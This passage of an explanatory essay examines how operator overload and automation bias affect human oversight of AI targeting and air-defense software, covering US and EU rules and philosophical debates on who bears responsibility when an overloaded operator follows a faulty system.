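Limiting the number of things a person supervises directly affects v. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. Each person controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance starts to suffer badly once people are busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

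This experiment is unusually relevant because it tested trained personnel under real time pressure, but it measured how well they redirected missiles, not whether they caught faulty advice. If the 70 percent figure carried over to the air-defense operator, she should spend at most 140 of her 200 seconds checking. At eight seconds per object, she could check everything only if she were limited to 17 objects, fewer than half of her forty.

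Under that limit, a commander planning a campaign can leave the other 23 for the next day. Air defense crews can't postpone an incoming attack, so people have to decide beforehand whether to add operators, rank the objects by danger, or let the software act alone on some of them. They have time to make that choice carefully. A load limit therefore combines both ideas of control, since the earlier decision protects the time that the later judgment needs.

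### What current rules require

#### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its current published text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association pointed out when the text appeared.

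Most of the directive's safeguards apply before anyone fires. The military must test weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show clearly what the operator has to do and what the system will do. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. These rules fit the idea that people can exercise control through design and earlier decisions. The policy section sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on an operator's workload.

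The senior review does not apply to supervised weapons that strike objects such as missiles to defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Operators have the least time in these situations. The exemption is reasonable because an incoming missile leaves little choice, but it means that the designers' ordinary tests have to establish whether supervision is realistic. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that recommends targets to a person, as Maven does, seems to fall outside it unless the software is part of a weapon.

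A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive is more permissive than this suggests. It calls for appropriate human judgment and includes a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which would be pointless if a person had to approve every attack.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year afterward, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. The revision was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would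 reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

Congress has considered requiring human judgment by law. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would write the directive into the annual defense bill. The committee's bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, but it does not describe what that judgment involves. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that without further means of accountability, the measure might preserve the appearance of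 control while actual control weakens.

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses the psychology of reliance more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

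For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. Requiring separate confirmation is stricter than having a second person in the room, which did not help in Skitka's simulated flights. It also halves the time available for each confirmation unless the organization hires more people.

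Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It would not have covered the strikes or air defense described earlier, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest aim, because warnings alone often fail to change what busy people do. A stricter rule could require an organization to test its reviewers at the busiest pace it expects, by inserting known errors into the output they check, and to report how many they catch. The American directive already requires realistic tests of hardware and software, and this rule would extend those tests to the people who approve the output.

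## Who is responsible when an overloaded operator follows a faulty system

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for a harm only if she had control over what she did and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. Matthias combines these conditions in *The responsibility gap* (2004), requiring that she know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives in light of those facts. Overload reduces an operator's control and her ability to know what she is doing, but it seldom removes either completely.

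Suppose the air-defense operator has read a warning that about one label in five is wrong. As before, she has 200 seconds, which is enough time to open only 25 of the 40 radar tracks. She approves an attack on an object labeled hostile without opening its track, because she thinks she has no time. The object is an airliner, and everyone aboard dies. Like the heavily loaded participants in Daly's experiment who had read the warning, she relied on software she had reason to doubt.

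### How overload weakens control and knowledge

The operator has to leave at least 15 labels unchecked, but she can choose which ones. If only ten of the forty objects are labeled hostile, she can check all ten in 80 seconds and use the remaining time to check some of the others. In that case, lack of time does not explain firing on the airliner. If all forty are labeled hostile, she can't check them all, but she still decides whether to fire on the objects she hasn't checked.

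Her knowledge is limited in a similar way. If the software's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 unchecked labels is wrong is

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.965.

The operator can be almost certain that she will accept a wrong label, but she doesn't know which one. Not knowing about the airliner counts against her only if she could have found out in time.

Matthias also mentions that holding someone responsible can mean expecting her to explain her intentions and beliefs, or regarding her as a proper object of reactions such as resentment or praise. The operator owes the families and her superiors an explanation, but whether she deserves blame is harder to settle. People who seem to disagree about her responsibility may mean different things by the word.

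### The case for holding her responsible

The operator's job was to catch the software's mistakes before they killed people. She was the last person who could have prevented the attack, and she knew the label might be wrong. If holding fire was safe, she needed no extra time to choose it.

The operator may also have accepted responsibility before the first object appeared. On the traditional view Matthias describes, someone who puts a machine into operation takes responsibility for the results as long as it works as specified. If the specification includes an error rate of one in five, the wrong label isn't a malfunction. An operator who takes a shift knowing she will have forty objects and such software is like the drunk driver, because her responsibility comes from an earlier choice.

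This argument requires that she knew about the load beforehand and could have refused it. A soldier may face punishment for refusing, and walking away from the screen during an attack could kill more people than staying. But she could at least have taken a few seconds to tell her commander that she could check only 25 objects. If she kept quiet through weeks of similar shifts, she shares responsibility for what followed. If she reported the problem and her commander told her to carry on, her share is much smaller.

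### The case for excusing her

Matthias holds that an operator with less control over a machine bears less responsibility for it, or none. For example, nobody would blame a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole and loses it during a sandstorm because visibility is poor and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. The air-defense operator has more control than the technician, so by the same reasoning she is only partly excused.

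Any other competent operator in her place would also leave at least 15 labels unchecked, and on average about three of those would be wrong. Blaming the operator for those three errors therefore means blaming her for the number of objects on the screen.

The excuse covers her failure to check, but not necessarily her decision to fire. If holding fire would have carried no risk, she needs a further reason for approving the attack. If the object could have been a missile heading for a crowded base, she may have such a reason, which would give her a justification and not merely an excuse. An excuse reduces a person's blame for a wrong choice, while a justification means the choice was right on the evidence she had, even though the result was terrible.

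Overload excuses an operator only if it was the reason she didn't check. If she also approves every label without checking on quiet days, she can't blame overload. In Skitka's flight simulation, many participants followed wrong instructions even though they could have checked them with little more than a glance.

### What makes automation bias wrong

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, ask when over-reliance is a moral failing. They distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which a person follows a system without checking readily accessible evidence against it, from a strong form, in which the person has seen such evidence and follows the system anyway. In an early flight simulation they describe, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75 percent shut down that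 engine, compared with 25 percent of those who used a traditional checklist. A pilot who complied without looking at the engine instruments would show the weak form, and one who complied after reading them would show the strong form.

Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as negligence, because the person ought to have checked. They regard strong bias as a kind of deference, in which the person treats the system's judgment as more authoritative than her own, and they think this deference is wrong.

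The first argument is that deferring to software can undermine an operator's autonomy. A radiologist may see signs of cancer, believe that the patient needs more tests, and still discharge him because the software calls the growth benign. She then acts against her own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument fails if she is unsure and sincerely trusts the software more. Her autonomy is then in doubt only if she keeps deferring as its errors accumulate. They add that organizations can produce deference by demanding long justifications from anyone who overrides the software, until staff no longer feel entitled to decide.

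The second reason concerns the people the decision affects. Organizations keep a human in a lethal process so that someone will weigh the reasons for and against killing a particular person. An operator who justifies the decision by saying that the system is usually right has given a reason about the software instead of reasons about the target. Jovchevski and colleagues even consider such a fatal error more troubling than the same error by a weapon openly authorized to decide.

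#### The warned operator

The warned operator fits neither weak nor strong bias well. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if a person in her role could recognize it without an unreasonable burden, and they name workload as a possible source of that burden. Once she has used all her time on 25 objects, the track of the twenty-sixth is not accessible, so failing to open it is not weak bias. It isn't strong bias either, because she has seen nothing that contradicts the airliner's label. The warning gives her a reason to doubt every label but does not show which ones are wrong.

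They accept this consequence, writing that errors caused by an operator's unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias. They argue that if the officers using Israel's Lavender system had no time to verify its targets, the resulting deaths were due to "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the software rather than bias. This shifts the blame from the officers to the people who arranged their work.

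That conclusion is persuasive for the twenty-sixth object but not for the first 25, whose tracks the operator could have opened. If she spent her time on objects labeled harmless and then approved an attack on the airliner without checking it, she may have been negligent in how she used her time, even if her workload was unreasonable.

The argument about judgment applies more directly to the operator. If she approved everything on the screen, nobody weighed any reason for killing the people on the airliner. But if she thought that she couldn't check this object and that holding fire was more dangerous, she weighed the situation herself rather than merely deferring to the system. An operator can therefore exercise moral judgment about a label she has no time to verify.

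Jovchevski and colleagues trace strong bias to excessive trust, so their account fits poorly when an operator distrusts the software. They also sometimes judge bias by results, as when they treat the 38 correct answers that Rosbach's pathologists gave up as cases of strong bias. A person who sensibly follows a generally better aid will sometimes lose a right answer. A game experiment they cite is more convincing. Among participants who thought another player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent cooperated when given advice to do so that was labeled as coming from AI. Similar advice from an expert had no significant effect.

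They recommend software that asks users to reconsider a recommendation or shows them evidence against it. They acknowledge that reconsidering takes some spare time, and that too many counterarguments could overload people further. The air-defense operator would need fewer objects to handle before either tool could help her.

### The people who set her conditions

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names operators who bear undue blame after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

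One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a headline, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

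Elish notes that these operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. The warned air-defense operator is in much the same position. In both cases, knowing about a fault makes the operator look more blameworthy without giving her the means to deal with it.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people aboard, had enough information to save the plane, but the plane's design made that information hard to use. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. At extreme angles, the computer discarded the readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but had not yet replaced them on this plane.

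Elish's concept describes how the public and official reports tend to assign blame, particularly in the United States. It does not measure how much blame the operators deserve or prescribe how courts should divide liability, and Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong. The concept is useful in the airliner case as a warning against looking no further than the operator's click.

#### What a warning transfers

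Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a weapon's makers warn buyers that it may attack the wrong target, responsibility for such attacks passes from the makers to the people who send it into battle anyway. Matthias likewise argues that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it lets the operator predict what the machine will do.

Warning an operator that a system is faulty gives her more control only if she can act on the warning. A commander who learns that one label in five is wrong can add staff, limit the number of objects or switch the software off. The operator can do none of these things, so the commander can't pass responsibility on to her by warning her.

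The commander also knows more about the risk, in one respect, than the operator does. Three unchecked errors in each 200-second period add up to about 300 over a hundred periods, so the commander can predict that this way of working will produce many errors. That is enough to make the commander responsible for running the risk, even though nobody could have named the airliner in advance. If the reports about Minab are right, the commanders who bypassed warnings about old intelligence had a similar choice.

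#### Command responsibility

Broadly, the military law doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for war crimes by their subordinates if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It fits the airliner case poorly because an overloaded operator's honest mistake may not be a war crime, and without a subordinate's crime, the commander is not liable under this doctrine.

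The moral case against the commander does not depend on the doctrine, because setting a load that makes checking impossible is the commander's own act. That act may be reckless even if the operator is innocent. The same applies to an official who buys software without asking how long a check takes, or a designer who tests it only with operators who have plenty of time. Finding one of these people responsible does not automatically clear the others. For example, a commander can be fully to blame for the load while the operator is to blame for checking harmless objects before hostile ones.

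### The claim that nobody is responsible

Matthias argues that machines that learn during use create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly take the blame. The manufacturer can't predict what the machine will do after it has adapted to its surroundings, and the operator can't control it. Expert supervision doesn't solve the problem if the machine has more information than the expert or works too fast for her. Since society is unlikely to give up such machines, Matthias concludes that law and moral practice must address the gap.

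Sparrow is stricter about autonomous weapons and considers it wrong to use them, because he holds that a just war requires someone to answer for each death. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. Its programmers could not foresee the decision, and the commanding officer did not make it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can act independently but can't bear full responsibility.

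Sparrow extends the problem to cases in which a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may have to decide within moments whether to fire, using a display on which AI has marked each object as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the display is wrong. The air-defense operator's situation is nearly the same, except that she has read a warning. The warning only slightly strengthens the case for holding her responsible if she had no time to use it.

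#### Replies

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replied in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that the argument wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. Commanders can be responsible because they are in command, even if they do not choose each target. In the airliner case, the attack depended on a decision to give one operator forty objects and software with this error rate. A commander who could have decided otherwise had control over the risk, even without seeing the label.

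Matthias might object that knowing an error rate does not settle who is responsible. In a similar case about elevators, Matthias argues that a statistic about their usual performance cannot rule out a particular error and so does not answer the question of responsibility. This objection has some force if we are asking who chose to kill these passengers, since nobody did, but much less if we are asking who chose to expose passengers to such errors, because the error rate is relevant to that choice.

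Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. This would guarantee that someone must answer to the victims' families, and it would give that person a strong motive to ask, before signing, how many objects each operator has to handle. But agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it, and an army might choose a volunteer who has no power over staffing. The proposal works best if the person who signs can also change the operators' working conditions.

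Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and looks for responsibility in the military chain of command. This approach suits cases of overload, in which one officer may choose the software, another set the pace and a third assign the staff, but each can blame the others. For the chain of command to close the responsibility gap, someone in it must have the duty to check whether the software, the pace and the staffing work together.

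Even so, a gap in responsibility can remain. Suppose an enemy launches far more missiles than anyone had reason to expect, the designers tested the software honestly, and the commander had asked for enough staff to meet any likely attack. The operator uses her time well but still approves one wrong label. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. Matthias describes how societies handle accidents that are nobody's fault, such as by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance. A government could compensate the victims' families in the same way.

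One case in which an overloaded operator follows a faulty system and no one can be held responsible would not meet Sparrow's condition for banning a weapon. The condition is that the weapon's nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Sparrow accepts that accidents for which no one is to blame occur in any war, but an army that overloads its operators every day can't count the resulting errors as such accidents.

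### Feeling less responsible

Whether operators feel responsible is a separate question from whether they are responsible. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) also distinguishes what people experience from what they should attribute to themselves, and warns that users may be too quick to shift responsibility onto AI systems.

The engineer Mary Cummings argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that an interface can act as a moral buffer, distancing people from the consequences of their decisions so that they may come to feel the computer is deciding. A menu command that accepts every recommendation at once, like the one in Daly's simulator, could have this effect on a busy operator, who would approve an attack without looking at the object. A moral buffer may make killing easier, but it does not by itself reduce anyone's responsibility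 for it.

#### Experiments on felt control

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing events through one's own actions. Psychologists often measure it indirectly, because the interval between an action and its effect tends to seem shorter when people act voluntarily. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian and colleagues (2012) had people use four levels of automation to steer a simulated aircraft away from conflicts. As the automation took over more of the deciding and steering, participants judged the interval to be longer and reported less control.

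In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) tested 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Each cadet played a drone operator who saw an enemy and nearby allied troops on a grid. If the operator did not attack, five allies would die. In the difficult trials, attacking exposed 10, 20 or 30 allies to a 10 to 50 percent risk of death. With 20 allies at a 40 percent risk, for example, an attack would kill eight on average, so holding fire was less deadly.

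The cadets used a basic display, a display with an added risk gauge, and software that recommended whether to attack. After each block of trials, they rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 to 100.

| Support | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Basic display | 84 |
| Risk gauge | 72 |
| Recommendation | 59 |

The ratings were about 25 points lower with the recommendation than with the basic display, but the cadets' estimates of the interval between their response and a tone did not differ significantly. The type of support also made no significant difference to how often they attacked. They chose the less deadly option 96 percent of the time with the recommendation and 93 percent with the gauge.

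The cadets kept full control, since they could ignore the recommendation and had up to 15 seconds to decide. Their lower ratings are therefore not evidence that they were less responsible. The software may even have given them more knowledge, which would normally increase their responsibility.

#### Adding time pressure

In a later experiment, reported in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a drone attack. Some scenarios had an obvious answer. In others, participants had to weigh killing enemies and protecting allies against the danger to civilians or infrastructure. They made decisions with and without AI advice, which appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. After seeing the outcome of each decision, they rated their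 responsibility on the same scale.

| Condition | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 75.2 |
| With AI advice | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale. In the morally difficult scenarios, the shorter limit lowered the average from 73.8 to 70.3. Salatino and colleagues had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI system. The only factor they report as affecting the decision to attack is the type of scenario, so the lower ratings are not evidence of greater reliance.

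The two decreases may also mean different things. People with four seconds have less opportunity to consider a decision, so feeling slightly less responsible might be accurate. But advice doesn't reduce that opportunity if they are free to reject it. The ratings can't settle this, because participants who felt equally responsible might have interpreted the scale differently.

People who feel less responsible do not necessarily act differently. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues compared decisions to shoot with and without software that labels objects on a screen. The software had no significant effect on people's choices, but the simulated battles were fairly simple and people felt confident in their own perception. Overloaded operators have less reason to trust their own perception, so the result may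 not apply to them.

#### Choosing to feel less responsible

Some people seem to use AI because it eases their conscience. In an experiment reported in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to transfer to another person and could involve an AI system in the decision. Those who involved it transferred less. Participants were more likely to involve the AI if they cared more about others or attributed more responsibility to the AI.

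This motive explains the air-defense operator's behavior poorly, because she doesn't choose her software, but it could apply to the officials who do. *Only giving orders?* (2018) raises the related possibility that when one person orders another to act, neither feels responsible, because the first did not carry out the act and the second did not choose it. If this happens between a commander and an operator, both may sincerely feel that someone else caused the death, although each could have prevented it.

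### How observers assign blame

Outsiders' judgments are no better evidence of responsibility than feelings are, but they affect what operators do. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one of them made an error, people mostly blamed that one, but they blamed the machine less when the human had also made an error. When an operator accepts a wrong label, both the operator and the software have made an error, so observers may pay too little attention to the faulty software.

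Public reaction to a real accident was similar. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognize her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Elish writes that press coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer before the public learned of those accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Early coverage may therefore be an especially poor guide to responsibility.

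Blame also depends on whether a person's choice looks conventional. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose patients suffered harm after the doctors accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. Accepting advice to give standard treatment could reduce a doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to give unusual treatment offered no similar protection.

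People may follow a system they do not trust, even when they have plenty of time, if overriding it could hurt their careers. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted how well software could predict future offenses but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. An air-defense operator might similarly expect more trouble for ignoring a correct warning than for accepting a wrong one. Her commander could reduce that fear by promising not to punish reasonable decisions to reject a warning.

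Neither the car experiment nor the medical one varied how busy the human was, so they do not show whether observers would accept overload as an excuse. Researchers could test this directly by describing to different people the same case of an operator approving a system's recommendation with fatal results, varying the number of objects on the operator's screen, and asking separately how responsible the operator, the commander and the designer were.

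### What she could have done and who could have changed the conditions

Much of the disagreement about the airliner is over what the operator could reasonably have done and who could have changed the conditions she worked under. Small changes to the story alter the answers to both questions.

| Situation | What the operator could have done | What others could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of forty labels are hostile | Check all ten in 80 seconds | Train operators to check hostile labels first |
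| All forty are hostile in a planned campaign | Refuse to approve unchecked targets | Spread the attacks over several days |
| All forty are hostile in a sudden attack | Check the 25 most doubtful objects | Provide a second operator in advance |

In the first situation, the operator bears considerable responsibility, unless her training taught her to work through the objects in order. In the second, the commander who set the pace is mainly to blame, and the operator's share depends on what would have happened to her if she had refused. In the third, she may have done everything anyone could ask of her.

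A second operator would have made a large difference in that last case, because two people with twenty objects each could have opened every radar track in 160 seconds. A superior who knew the error rate and refused a request for a second operator would be responsible for a risk that one more person could have removed. If nobody had asked for one, the inquiry would have to find out whose job it was to count the objects and time the checks.
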